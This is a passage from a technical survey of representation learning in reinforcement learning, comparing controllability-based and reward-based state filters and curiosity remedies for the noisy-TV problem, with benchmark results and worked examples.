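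*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the biased-policy problem. It analyses a linear model in which the change between two observations is the agent's effect plus noise, which may include other agents' actions. The code keeps whatever varies most, so if it has room for one number, and the background changes have variance 4 while the agent's effect has variance 1, it records the background. The paper also shows that correlations between observations and actions weaken the code's focus on the agent's effect, so it recommends collecting data with more random behaviour. This supports the warning about biased policies, although the paper's model has no action labels. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) excludes the problem by definition, because it treats exogenous noise as independent of both the agent's state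 and its action.

### Planning with half of the representation

In CF-JEPA, the controllable block of 128 numbers, written zᶜ, and the uncontrollable block of 64, written zᵘ, each have their own forward model, but only the one for zᶜ receives the action. The full loss is

L = L_fwd + α L_inv + β L_adv + γ L_SIGReg

The inverse loss L_inv applies only to zᶜ, while the adversarial loss L_adv removes information about the action from zᵘ. A network learns to predict the action from zᵘ, and training reverses its gradient before applying it to the encoder. SIGReg keeps both blocks from collapsing. The planner compares its predictions with the goal image using only zᶜ.

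This representation might encode a moving cart in zᵘ, which can hold things that the actions don't affect. But the planner doesn't read zᵘ, so the cart still couldn't change the plan.

Byrd and colleagues tested robustness by adding coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image. They trained the models on images with rectangles too. These are the success rates, with the clean results for the first two systems taken from the original papers:

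| Task | Rectangles | SIGReg only | Inverse loss only | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Push-T | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Push-T | 64 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| TwoRoom | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | not tested | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| OGBench-Cube | 0 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
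| OGBench-Cube | 128 | not tested | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With two rectangles, CF-JEPA clearly beat the model trained with only the inverse loss only on Reacher. The larger differences on Push-T and TwoRoom appeared when rectangles crowded the edges. The inverse-loss model's results also varied widely in those crowded settings (the standard deviation on Push-T with 64 rectangles was 0.25) because some training runs collapsed.

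Byrd and colleagues measured the collapse on Reacher with the *participation ratio*. If λᵢ is the variance of the vectors along their i-th principal direction, the ratio is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is 2 when the variance is split equally between two directions and 1 when it is all in one direction. Adding two rectangles lowered the ratio from 3.7 to 1.0 for the inverse-loss model and from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA. Reacher may be difficult because its arm is thin and fills little of the image.

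The rectangles may not be the only cause. Boylan and Hokamp's version of the inverse loss collapsed in two of three training runs on Reacher without distractors. CF-JEPA also uses SIGReg to protect against collapse, and no system in the comparison combines SIGReg and an inverse loss without splitting the representation. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the split.

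Because the cube task hardly depends on the current image, Byrd and colleagues added a task that does. A robot arm holds a cube and must move it to a goal position by setting its joint angles, which the model must infer from the picture. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 3 centimetres, CF-JEPA succeeded in 53% of trials, the inverse-loss model in 38% and the SIGReg model in 36%. With a tolerance of 6 centimetres, CF-JEPA and the inverse-loss model performed almost equally, at 83% and 79%.

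### Why distractors helped on Push-T

CF-JEPA did better on Push-T with two rectangles (0.87) than on clean images (0.78). Byrd and colleagues suspect that needed information from clean images had leaked into zᵘ, the block that the planner ignores. SIGReg pushes both blocks to contain something that varies. A clean Push-T image contains nothing uncontrollable, so training fills zᵘ with information about the task. When rectangles are present, they can fill zᵘ instead. The other tasks have some background that can also fill it.

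Two checks support this explanation. Training with rectangles raised the R² of probes on zᶜ by 0.07 for the block's angle and by 0.10 for its position. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 on clean images, so the improvement came from training and not from the test images. The evidence is indirect, and it would be stronger if a probe had found the missing information in zᵘ or if planning with both zᶜ and zᵘ had restored the score on clean images.

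The loss functions make it plausible that information about the block, rather than the disc, would leak into zᵘ. The disc's motion reveals the action, so the inverse loss pushes information about the disc into zᶜ and the adversarial loss pushes it out of zᵘ. The block moves only on contact, so both losses affect it weakly.

This leak happened in a task with no moving obstacle or distractors. A designer who sets aside 64 numbers for uncontrollable variables is guessing how much of the scene is uncontrollable, and if the guess is wrong, the planner can lose information about things the agent controls.

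### Do the benchmarks contain anything to react to?

None of these tasks requires the agent to react to an object that moves on its own. The walls in TwoRoom stand still, and nothing but the arm moves in Reacher. The block in Push-T and the cube in OGBench-Cube move when the agent acts on them. The rectangles do move on their own, but Byrd and colleagues placed them where they couldn't cover the task, and touching them has no consequences.

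In these experiments, the goal is the only decision-relevant thing the agent doesn't control, and the planner receives it separately as an image of the agent or the object already in the desired position. An encoder that represents only controllable things can therefore still represent the goal. This avoids the problem Rudolph and colleagues described, where the target is part of the scene and the encoder leaves it out.

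The reported results therefore show robustness only to things that are safe to ignore. A model with no information about independently moving objects could get a perfect score on these tests. A small change would make the tests more informative. Some of the rectangles could cross the workspace, and a trial could count as a failure if the robot touched one. CF-JEPA's planner would then need information that it is designed to ignore. Higher scores on the existing tests can't show how well it would perform, because the best strategy there is to ignore every rectangle.

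### A person beside the robot

Byrd and colleagues mention such a case, in which a person works next to the robot. If the person moves the cube or holds the arm, the two parts of the scene are no longer independent, and a model of these interactions could use the person's position to improve its predictions.

However, modelling the interactions might not be enough. Nobody gets hit in careful recordings, so the data may contain no examples of the person affecting the arm. The equation that separates the two parts then fits the data well, but the person still matters for decisions because the robot must stop or go around them.

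If the operators stopped the arm whenever someone came close, the person's position would help predict the action. The adversarial loss would then push the position out of zᵘ, because the network that predicts the action from zᵘ has no access to the arm's motion. But the position might not end up in zᶜ, where the arm's motion already reveals the action and the person's unpredictable steps would add to the forward loss. The encoder could lower both the adversarial and forward losses by leaving the person out of zᵘ and zᶜ.

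*Intercepting the Future* (2026) deals with robots that handle moving objects, including those on conveyor belts, those moved by people and those that roll away after contact. Its system uses the instruction and the motion in the image to select the relevant parts of the scene, and predicts where they will go. It can select an object whether or not the robot controls it.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that when a robot navigates among people or machines that don't coordinate with it, its planner needs a model of how the surroundings will change while it moves. The planner can predict the others' paths, or it can assume only a limit on how they move and plan for the worst case. The second approach doesn't need accurate predictions, but in a dense crowd the planner may find no permissible way forward, and the robot freezes.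 Both approaches need the other agents' locations, which a planner restricted to the controllable part of the state may not know.

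## The noisy television, with and without a remote control

A robot that plans using only what it controls may miss a person standing next to it. Inverse-dynamics features can also make the opposite mistake and keep something useless because the agent's actions change it. The best-known example comes from research on *curiosity*, in which an agent earns a bonus for observations it predicts badly, and the features determine what counts as a surprise.

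### Surprise as a reward

Curiosity is meant for tasks in which rewards are rare. In one test by Pathak and colleagues, the agent receives 1 point for reaching a vest in a nine-room map of the video game *Doom* and nothing otherwise. Even the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent that moves at random will almost never reach the vest and has almost no reward to learn from. The designer therefore adds an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the agent's software calculates.

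The simplest bonus is the error of a forward model. In a room the agent has never visited, the model predicts the next image badly, so the bonus is high. As the agent gathers data there, the model improves, the bonus shrinks, and the agent gets a larger bonus by going somewhere new.

This works only where the model can improve. Suppose a screen in one room turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error never falls below 0.25, however long the model trains. The error in an ordinary corridor may start higher, but it falls towards zero. Eventually the screen gives a larger bonus than anything else in the building, and the agent stays in front of it, a failure known as the *noisy-TV problem*.

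According to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and described the trap in a second paper the same year. His remedy was to reward a fall in the error, since the error on a random screen never falls. Pathak and colleagues (2017) took their example of a television showing white noise from a later paper by Schmidhuber, but they considered his remedy impractical because, they wrote, there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

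### Measuring surprise on inverse-dynamics features

Their own solution was to change what the model predicts. An encoder φ learns from the inverse loss, and a forward model predicts the next features φ̂(sₜ₊₁) from the present features and the action. The bonus is the error in the features instead of the pixels:

bonus = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where η sets its size. A screen that changes by itself is no help in identifying the agent's action, so the encoder has no reason to represent it. If the encoder leaves it out, the screen adds nothing to the bonus.

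To test this, Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and started it 270 steps from the vest. The agent with inverse features still learned to find the vest every time. An agent with a bonus for pixel errors did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise. From the farthest room, without noise, the agent with inverse features succeeded in 66% of its three runs, presumably two, and the pixel-error agent succeeded in none of its three.

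So the control test does remove noise that the agent can't influence.

### What can affect the agent

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to do more than that. They sorted everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls; things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as another driver's vehicle; and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it, such as leaves in a breeze. They wanted the features to leave out only the third group.

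The training method divides these things differently, and the paper describes that division inconsistently. According to the introduction, the network has no incentive to represent what does not affect the agent, which would exclude only the leaves. According to the method section, it has no incentive to represent anything "not influenced by the agent's actions", which also excludes the other driver's vehicle. The second description fits the loss, which does not reward the encoder for representing a crossing vehicle before a collision.

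The broader claim has nevertheless persisted. In *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and Kim (2024) train an encoder with the same loss and list passing vehicles among the things it captures, but their experiments, in grid worlds and Atari games, don't test this. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) were more cautious in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, even though Pathak was a coauthor. They warn that inverse features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, and their table of desirable properties lists "maybe" for whether these features are sufficient.

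A 2017 result on *Super Mario Bros.* doesn't establish the broader claim. An agent trained on curiosity alone learned to dodge and kill enemies, which it doesn't control but which can affect it. However, a separate network chooses the agent's actions and reads the game's images directly, and only the bonus depends on φ. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the agent avoids enemies because dying confines it to parts of the game it already knows. It could learn this even if φ contained no information about enemies.

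Leaving the vehicle out of φ may create a new noisy television. Suppose a car pulls out at the junction regardless of traffic, and half the time a vehicle hits it. Let φ record only whether the car reached the far side (1) or not (0). The forward model cannot tell whether a vehicle is coming, so it predicts 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25 on every attempt. If φ included the vehicle, the model could predict the collision and the error would fall to about zero. Burda and colleagues point out that missing information can trap a curious agent just as true randomness can. These studies did not include a case like the junction, but the example suggests that a curious agent with such features could keep earning a bonus for pulling out in front of traffic.

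### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues studied curiosity in 54 environments, mostly without reward from the task. They defined the curiosity bonus as the *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the forward model gave to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the average surprisal of a random event equals its entropy, so the agent will seek out the most random events. In practice they used the model's squared prediction error, which has the same weakness.

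They compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, autoencoder features (from a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), and random features (from an untrained network). Pixels worked badly everywhere and the autoencoder was somewhat unstable, so most of the later experiments used inverse and random features. These two performed similarly, with inverse features doing better in 55% of the Atari games.

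The television experiment uses a maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents with either kind of feature usually learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. Burda and colleagues show the slowdown in learning curves but give no single figure for it.

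Random features failed as expected, because they don't filter out noise. Inverse features were supposed to filter it out, and had worked despite white noise a year earlier, but they failed here too. The obvious difference is the remote control, but we can't tell from the maze experiment alone whether it caused the failure, because the experiment didn't include a television that changes channels by itself.

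### What two frames reveal about the action

A small calculation shows why the remote control matters. An agent has a remote control for a television with eight channels. Half the time it presses the button, and the television switches to one of the eight channels at random, possibly the same one. Otherwise it does nothing, and the channel stays the same. Before anyone looks at the screen, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the agent pressed the button.

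The second frame alone gives no information about the action, because every channel is equally likely whether or not the agent pressed the button. Seeing both frames gives 0.72 bits. If they differ, the agent must have pressed the button. They match with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, and in that case the probability of a press is only 1/9, which leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 9/16 × 0.50 = 0.28 bits, down from 1 bit before seeing the frames. If the television changed channels at random at every step regardless of the action, even both frames would give no information about it.

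The agent thus controls when the picture changes but not what appears. In the earlier notation, p(u′ | u) becomes p(u′ | u, a), so this factor no longer cancels in Bayes' rule.

An encoder could try to record only part of the picture, for example by sorting the channels into two groups of four. This table shows how much the inverse model would then learn about the action, and how much surprise would remain each time the agent pressed the button:

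| What the encoder records | Information about the action | Surprise per press |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Which of two groups | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Which of four groups | 0.55 bits | 2 bits |
| Which of eight channels | 0.72 bits | 3 bits |

Each added detail improves the inverse model and raises the bonus for pressing the button. No amount of training lowers the values in the last column, because a forward model can't predict which channel will come up, even with the button press as an input.

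In *catcher*, an optimal player's moves depended on the fruit, but the encoder could ignore the fruit because the action could be inferred from the paddle alone. The television in the maze is harder to ignore, because pressing the button and doing nothing presumably both leave the agent where it is, and only the screen distinguishes them. The forward loss favours leaving the screen out, but Pathak and colleagues weighted it at only 0.2, against 0.8 for the inverse loss.

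### Subtracting the expected noise

Later methods mostly replace the test of control with a test of whether the agent could still learn to predict what it sees. A good exploration bonus would reward only *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, and not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects.

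Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the second kind and subtract it. Their network predicts the next image and also a variance σ̂² for each pixel, which states how far off it expects to be. The bonus is the average over all pixels of

(error)² − η σ̂²

and the loss for each pixel is

L = (error)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

The first term penalizes large errors more when the predicted variance is small. The second penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. For the black-and-white screen, this average is 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

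They first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A bonus based on ordinary prediction error stayed larger for the random pairs, while the corrected bonus became equal for both kinds. They then let agents explore grid mazes of four and six rooms with a television that responded to one of the actions. Only the agent with the corrected bonus explored much of the maze. Without the television, it did about as well as an ordinary curious agent.

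This approach can fail because a large error looks the same whether it comes from noise or inexperience. Early in training, the network can treat its errors in a new room as noise, which removes the bonus where the agent should explore.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's remedy returned in Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, with a practical way of measuring progress. The agent updates its forward model at regular intervals. A second network learns from a record of past errors how large the error *used to be* for a given observation and action. The bonus is

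bonus = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

If the error in a corridor falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. For the black-and-white screen, the error stays at 0.25, so the bonus is zero.

On the digit pairs, this bonus reached zero for both kinds after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Hou and colleagues also tested both kinds of television in a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. In one version, a wall showed random pixels at every step. In the other, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. Their agent visited 1,434 positions in the first and 1,340 in the second, more than any other method. The competing methods did worse in both versions, and more so when the agent's own action triggered the noise.

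Their clearest figures for inverse features come from *MountainCar*, a simple task in which a car drives in a valley. The noisy version adds a control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
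|---|---|---|
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

With noise added, inverse features went from nearly the best result to the worst. The test is harsh because an agent that keeps triggering the noise also stops moving. Learning progress lost the least, but it explored less than two of the other methods when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with the variation between its runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). Subtracting noise did poorly even when there was no noise, which would fit the weakness described above, though it may also reflect how well Hou and colleagues tuned a rival method.

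### Rewarding disagreement

The third remedy uses several forward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same data. They all come to predict 0.5 for the black-and-white screen, so their predictions are wrong but identical. Five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for what is behind a door that the agent has never opened. The variance of these predictions is 0.08, and the agent receives a bonus for it.

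Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, refine this idea, which an earlier method called Plan2Explore already used. Their agent plans in a world model, over imagined sequences of 15 steps. If Kₜ is the disagreement at step t, the bonus is

bonus = log(Kₜ + noise level − part of Kₜ that earlier steps already cover)

The subtraction stops the agent from repeatedly collecting the full bonus for the same gap in its knowledge. The noise level, which the program estimates from the models' past errors, makes very small disagreements count for little.

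Joseph and colleagues designed their televisions so that the agent controls when the noise changes but not what it changes to. In two grid-world tasks, the action "drop" gives the floor new random colours, and in a third it recolours an orb. The action is otherwise useless in these tasks. The agents received no reward from the task, and the researchers counted how often they happened to complete it. With the noise, successes fell to almost none in all three tasks for both curiosity on inverse features and *random network distillation*. Random network distillation rewards novelty by training one network to copy a fixed random network and giving a bonus wherever the copy is still poor. Only the two methods based on disagreement kept succeeding, and the new one did better than Plan2Explore in every task.

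The results were less uniform in simulated robot tasks. When a four-legged robot could recolour the walls of its maze, the agent with inverse features hardly got beyond its starting area. In a puzzle with nine buttons, where pressing the middle one changed the robot's colours, the same method's coverage fell only moderately. Pressing that button is also a move in the puzzle, so an agent attracted by the colours may still have explored useful configurations. Disagreement is an imperfect filter too, because models' predictions agree about noise only after the models have trained on enough of it. Plan2Explore covered less of the walking robot's maze once the wall colours could change, although Joseph and colleagues describe disagreement as immune to such noise by construction.

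### Novelty and a goal

A television without a remote control can still distract an agent if its exploration bonus doesn't filter out things the agent can't control. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent driven by random network distillation with one that always heads for states that its learned features represent as similar to a given goal. Both had to cross a maze of four rooms. In one room, an extra number in the agent's observations changed randomly at every step, whatever the agent did.

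The novelty-driven agent spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the goal-driven agent, even after it had found the goal. The noise had a much smaller effect on task success. Without the noise, the goal-driven agent succeeded 98% of the time and the novelty-driven agent 90%. The noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%. The two agents differ in their whole learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

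In a second experiment, the agent could fully control the extra number, as a drone controls its height. The start and the goal were both at height zero, so the agent never needed to change height. After 300,000 steps, the novelty-driven agent had visited 65% of the possible positions and the goal-driven agent 40%. An inverse model would not help, because height is as controllable as the agent's position in the maze. Height is also perfectly predictable, so a bonus for learning progress or disagreement would fade once the agent had learned how height works. Exploring other heights wastes time because the goal is at height zero, and none of these bonuses takes the goal's location into account.

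### A misleading bonus and a missing variable

The noisy television and the missing vehicle do different kinds of damage. The agents of Burda and colleagues chose their actions from the images themselves, not from the features behind the bonus. The bonus gave them a reason to stay with the television, but the features hid nothing in view from their policy network, which may help explain why some of them eventually learned the task. An agent that must choose its actions from inverse features alone is in a different position. If the features omit the vehicle, no change to the bonus will let it see the vehicle. This table sets out what happens when the same features serve each purpose:

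| Error in the features | If they only determine the bonus | If the policy reads nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| They omit another driver's vehicle | The agent gets no bonus for learning how the vehicle moves, but can still see it and avoid it | The agent cannot react to the vehicle |
| They include a television with a remote control | The agent keeps collecting a bonus for changing channels | The picture takes up capacity, but the agent can learn to ignore it |

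The remedies from 2021, 2025 and 2026 repair only the lower left cell. They don't provide a general rule for what a policy should observe, because predictability doesn't determine relevance. A policy can ignore steadily drifting clouds, which are easy to predict, but a driver who brakes at random matters a great deal even though the braking is hard to predict. Learnability is still the better choice for setting a bonus, since the agent stops receiving a bonus for watching the clouds once it can predict them.

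Selecting features by controllability fails both to keep relevant variables and to filter out distractions. It excludes the other driver's vehicle, which Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to include, and it includes the television as soon as the agent holds the remote control.

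## A green television and a noisy sensor as parts of the reward

A filter that keeps whatever helps predict the reward restores the crossing vehicle to the state, but it also keeps the shower that takes 2 points off the reward. The shower changes the reward but not the best action, and Wang and colleagues tested their Denoised MDP on distractors of this kind.

### A television that the robot can tint

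RoboDesk is a simulated robot arm at a desk. Wang and colleagues added a large television that plays natural videos. Pressing a green button on the desk turns on a small green light and tints the television picture green. The robot earns reward for holding its arm close to the button, pressing it, and for the amount of green on the screen.

The amount of green depends partly on the robot and partly on the video. Suppose greenness runs from 0 to 1, a desert scene has a greenness of 0.2 and a forest scene 0.6, and pressing the button adds 0.3. The robot then gets a reward of 0.5 during the desert scene and 0.9 during the forest scene if it presses the button, and 0.2 and 0.6 if it doesn't. It gets more reward by doing nothing during the forest scene than by pressing the button during the desert scene, but pressing is better by 0.3 in both scenes. The content of the video is therefore reward-relevant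 but not decision-relevant.

The television can still make learning difficult. To estimate the best achievable score, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on the simulator's internal state instead of images. This agent failed to learn from the real reward, probably because the television affected that reward so strongly. They therefore gave the agent a reward that ignored the video.

RoboDesk also has blocks that the arm can move, flickering lights, a shaking camera and a button sensor that drifts randomly, so a low score doesn't show which distractor caused it.

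### A sensor that picks up the background

Another experiment separates the effect of reward noise more clearly. It uses three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark: making a cheetah run, making a two-legged figure walk, and making a jointed arm reach for a ball. In one version, a natural video replaces the plain background. In the next, the simulator also takes the average brightness of one patch of the video, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a sensor reading it uses to compute the reward. This reading is the cheetah's speed, the walker's torso height, or the arm's distance from the ball.

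As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the noise doesn't always simply add to the reward, because the reward is a non-linear function of the reading. Suppose the reward equals the speed reading up to a cap of 1. Speeding up from 0.5 to 0.8 normally raises the reward by 0.3. If the patch adds 0.4 to the reading, the same change raises the reward by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 1. But running faster never lowers the reward, so the cheetah doesn't need to see the patch.

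In support of this, an agent that received the true state of the body but no information about the background averaged 920 points out of 1,000 with the noisy sensor and 910 without it.

### Why reward-based filters keep the noise

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, presented a method known as TIA, which splits a world model into a task part s⁺ and a distractor part s⁻. The two parts reconstruct the image together, and the policy reads only s⁺. The task part has to predict the reward. The distractor part has to contain no information about it:

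I(rₜ; sₜ⁻) = 0

To enforce this, training teaches a small network to predict the reward from s⁻ and alters s⁻ to make those predictions fail. The distractor part, s⁻, also has to reconstruct as much of the image as it can by itself. Otherwise, it could stay empty and leave the whole scene to s⁺.

The noisy sensor breaks the assumption behind this method. Suppose the patch moves the reward up or down by 0.2. If s⁻ contains the patch, the small network can use it to reduce the squared error by 0.04, which is 0.02 in TIA's reward loss. On RoboDesk, Wang and colleagues gave this term a weight of 25,000, following Fu and colleagues' advice to match the size of the image loss. With that weight, keeping the patch in s⁻ would add 500 to the loss. Moving it to s⁺ removes this penalty and improves the reward prediction, so training moves the noise into s⁺, which the policy reads.

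TIA doesn't test for controllability, so it doesn't remove a crossing vehicle merely because the agent can't control it. Fu and colleagues give cars on the road as an example of something relevant and leaves in the wind as an example of a distractor. They also suspect that TIA depends on a reward with little noise.

*Bisimulation* uses the reward in a different way. It groups two states if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, based the method DBC on a softer version, which measures how far apart two states are:

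d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { (1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(s₁, s₂, a) }

Here R is the reward, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the distance between the two distributions of next states, and it depends on d. DBC trains its encoder so that the distances between the encoder's vectors match a version of d that uses only the current policy's action.

Suppose two moments on RoboDesk differ only in the video, which shows the desert in one and the forest in the other. Every action brings 0.4 more reward when the forest is showing. The best action is the same in both, but with c = 0.9 the bisimulation distance between them is at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the encoder has to record how green the video is. But bisimulation also preserves the value of each state and keeps uncontrollable things that matter. In Zhang and colleagues' driving example, the encoding should depend on the direction of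 the road and the locations of other cars, but not on the clouds.

### A separate branch for uncontrollable reward

Denoised MDPs put this noise in y, the part of the state that the agent can drop, and keep the rest in x. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for their main experiments, both parts help to reconstruct the image, and the predicted reward is the sum r_x + r_y. Training minimises

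L = L_recon + α (KL_x + β KL_y)

L_recon measures the errors in the reconstructed image and reward. KL_x measures how much information x takes from each new image beyond what the model had predicted, and KL_y does the same for y. The weight β is at most 1. On RoboDesk, α was 2 and β was 0.125, so the loss penalized information in x eight times as heavily as information in y.

Suppose each new video frame adds 20 nats of unpredictable information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The first 3 nats in x carry no penalty, so the penalty for storing the frame there is 2 × 17 = 34. The penalty for storing it in y is 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the video goes to y.

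The arm is assigned to x for a different reason. If it moves left or right at random, the model for y can't predict the direction because it doesn't receive the action. Placing the arm in y would therefore add 0.69 nats of surprise per step, for a penalty of 0.17. The model for x receives the action and can predict the movement, so placing the arm there adds almost no penalty.

The policy takes only x as input and trains only on r_x, so the video is absent from both its input and its reward. Dietterich and colleagues similarly subtracted the exogenous reward before training.

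Images decoded from the two branches on RoboDesk show this separation. The x branch captured the arm, the button, the desk light and the green hue, while the y branch captured the video, the camera's movement and the lighting. TIA's distractor part captured nothing. The noisy reward may not be the only cause of that failure, since a shaking camera moves everything in the picture and TIA's mask can't separate that movement from the scene. Denoised MDP also generally achieved the highest returns there over five runs, though Wang and colleagues report the returns as learning curves without exact figures.

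### Scores with and without the noisy sensor

These are the average scores on the three control tasks, with standard deviations. Dreamer, the world model that TIA and Denoised MDP build on, keeps everything in one state.

| Method | Plain background | Video background | Video and noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised MDP | 801 ± 97 | 598 ± 118 | 563 ± 143 |
| TIA | 770 ± 97 | 407 ± 225 | 261 ± 200 |
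| Dreamer | 849 ± 137 | 228 ± 103 | 212 ± 90 |
| DBC | 297 ± 73 | 188 ± 67 | 80 ± 36 |

Denoised MDP has the highest score in the last column, but it already led by a wide margin before the sensor became noisy. The change between the last two columns is a better measure of the effect of reward noise. DBC's score fell by 57% and TIA's by 36%, but Denoised MDP's fell by only 6%. One would expect this pattern if the noise reached the policy's input in DBC and TIA.

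The evidence is weaker than it looks from those percentages. TIA's results varied so much that a drop of 146 points over five runs could be chance. DBC's drop is clearer, but Wang and colleagues got some of the scores from DBC's developers and produced the others with the public code, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Dreamer lost only 7% although it filters nothing, which shows that keeping the noise doesn't always do much further damage. The moving background had already removed most of Dreamer's score.

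Wang and colleagues also trained policies on the same kinds of world model with Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm from the *catcher* experiment. When the sensor became noisy, TIA's score fell from 318 to 197 and Denoised MDP's from 310 to 288. All four scores are lower than those in the table, but TIA again lost more than Denoised MDP.

### IFactor keeps the background and scores higher

With the noisy sensor, the reward-relevant variables that IFactor gives its policy include the background, as Liu and colleagues state in their own classification. They ran IFactor three times on each task and compared it with Denoised MDP:

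| Task | IFactor, video | IFactor, video and noisy sensor | Denoised MDP, video | Denoised MDP, video and noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 573 ± 193 | 456 ± 88 | 431 ± 111 | 400 ± 190 |
| Walker | 917 ± 52 | 701 ± 174 | 790 ± 113 | 661 ± 120 |
| Reaching arm | 963 ± 10 | 839 ± 51 | 544 ± 121 | 561 ± 182 |

IFactor did better than Denoised MDP on every task, even with the noisy sensor. But the noise lowered IFactor's average by about 150 points, from 818 to 665, and Denoised MDP's by only about 50, from 588 to 541. This suggests that keeping the noise hurts performance, but that IFactor's other advantages outweigh the harm. IFactor also scored higher on plain backgrounds, averaging 921 to Denoised MDP's 801, so a large part of its lead is unrelated to reward noise.

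On RoboDesk, the two methods performed about equally. Liu and colleagues then trained new policies on different parts of IFactor's representation. A policy trained on both reward-relevant groups did better than one trained on only the controllable group.

That result is more likely due to how IFactor defines a controllable variable than to any benefit the robot gets from watching the video. IFactor counts a variable as controllable only if an action affects it within one step. In Liu and colleagues' test with a pole balanced on a cart, IFactor put the cart's position in the controllable group and the pole's angle in the uncontrollable one, because a push affects the pole one step later than the cart. The uncontrollable group on RoboDesk may likewise contain part of the arm's motion.

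IFactor also classed the green hue as irrelevant to the reward, although the reward rises with it. This does not make the policy worse, because the button's state determines the hue and the model already records that state.

### What the same penalty does to a stoplight

The penalty that moves the video into y can also move a traffic light into y if the reduction in information outweighs the loss of accuracy in predicting the reward.

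Suppose a car earns 1 point for obeying a light and 0 for disobeying it, and each light is red or green with equal chance. Recording the colour takes 0.69 nats. With the RoboDesk weights, and with the free 3 nats already in use, this adds 1.39 to the loss if the colour is in x and 0.17 if it is in y, a difference of 1.21. If the colour is in y, the model has to predict the reward as the sum of one part that depends on stopping or going and another that depends on the colour. The best such prediction is 0.5 in all four cases, which adds 0.125 to the loss if the reward loss is half the squared error, as in TIA. The total loss is therefore lower with the colour in y, where the policy can't use it, and the car's average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

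The result depends on the scale of the reward. If obeying the light earned 10 points instead of 1, the error would add 12.5 to the loss, and the model would put the light in x. It would do the same if each colour affected the reward for ten steps or more, since the information would add to the loss once but reduce the error at every step. The variables most likely to be left out of x are those that affect the reward briefly and by a small amount.

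TIA and bisimulation don't have this bias, because they don't penalise information more heavily when the agent can't control it. They keep both the light and the noise. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* criticised Denoised MDP for overlooking uncontrollable influences on the reward, and also found that Denoised MDP's results were more variable and only moderate in tests with distractors.

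### Which tests could reveal the error

On RoboDesk, a model that removed everything uncontrollable could get a perfect score. The same is true of the cheetah and the walker, where only the body matters.

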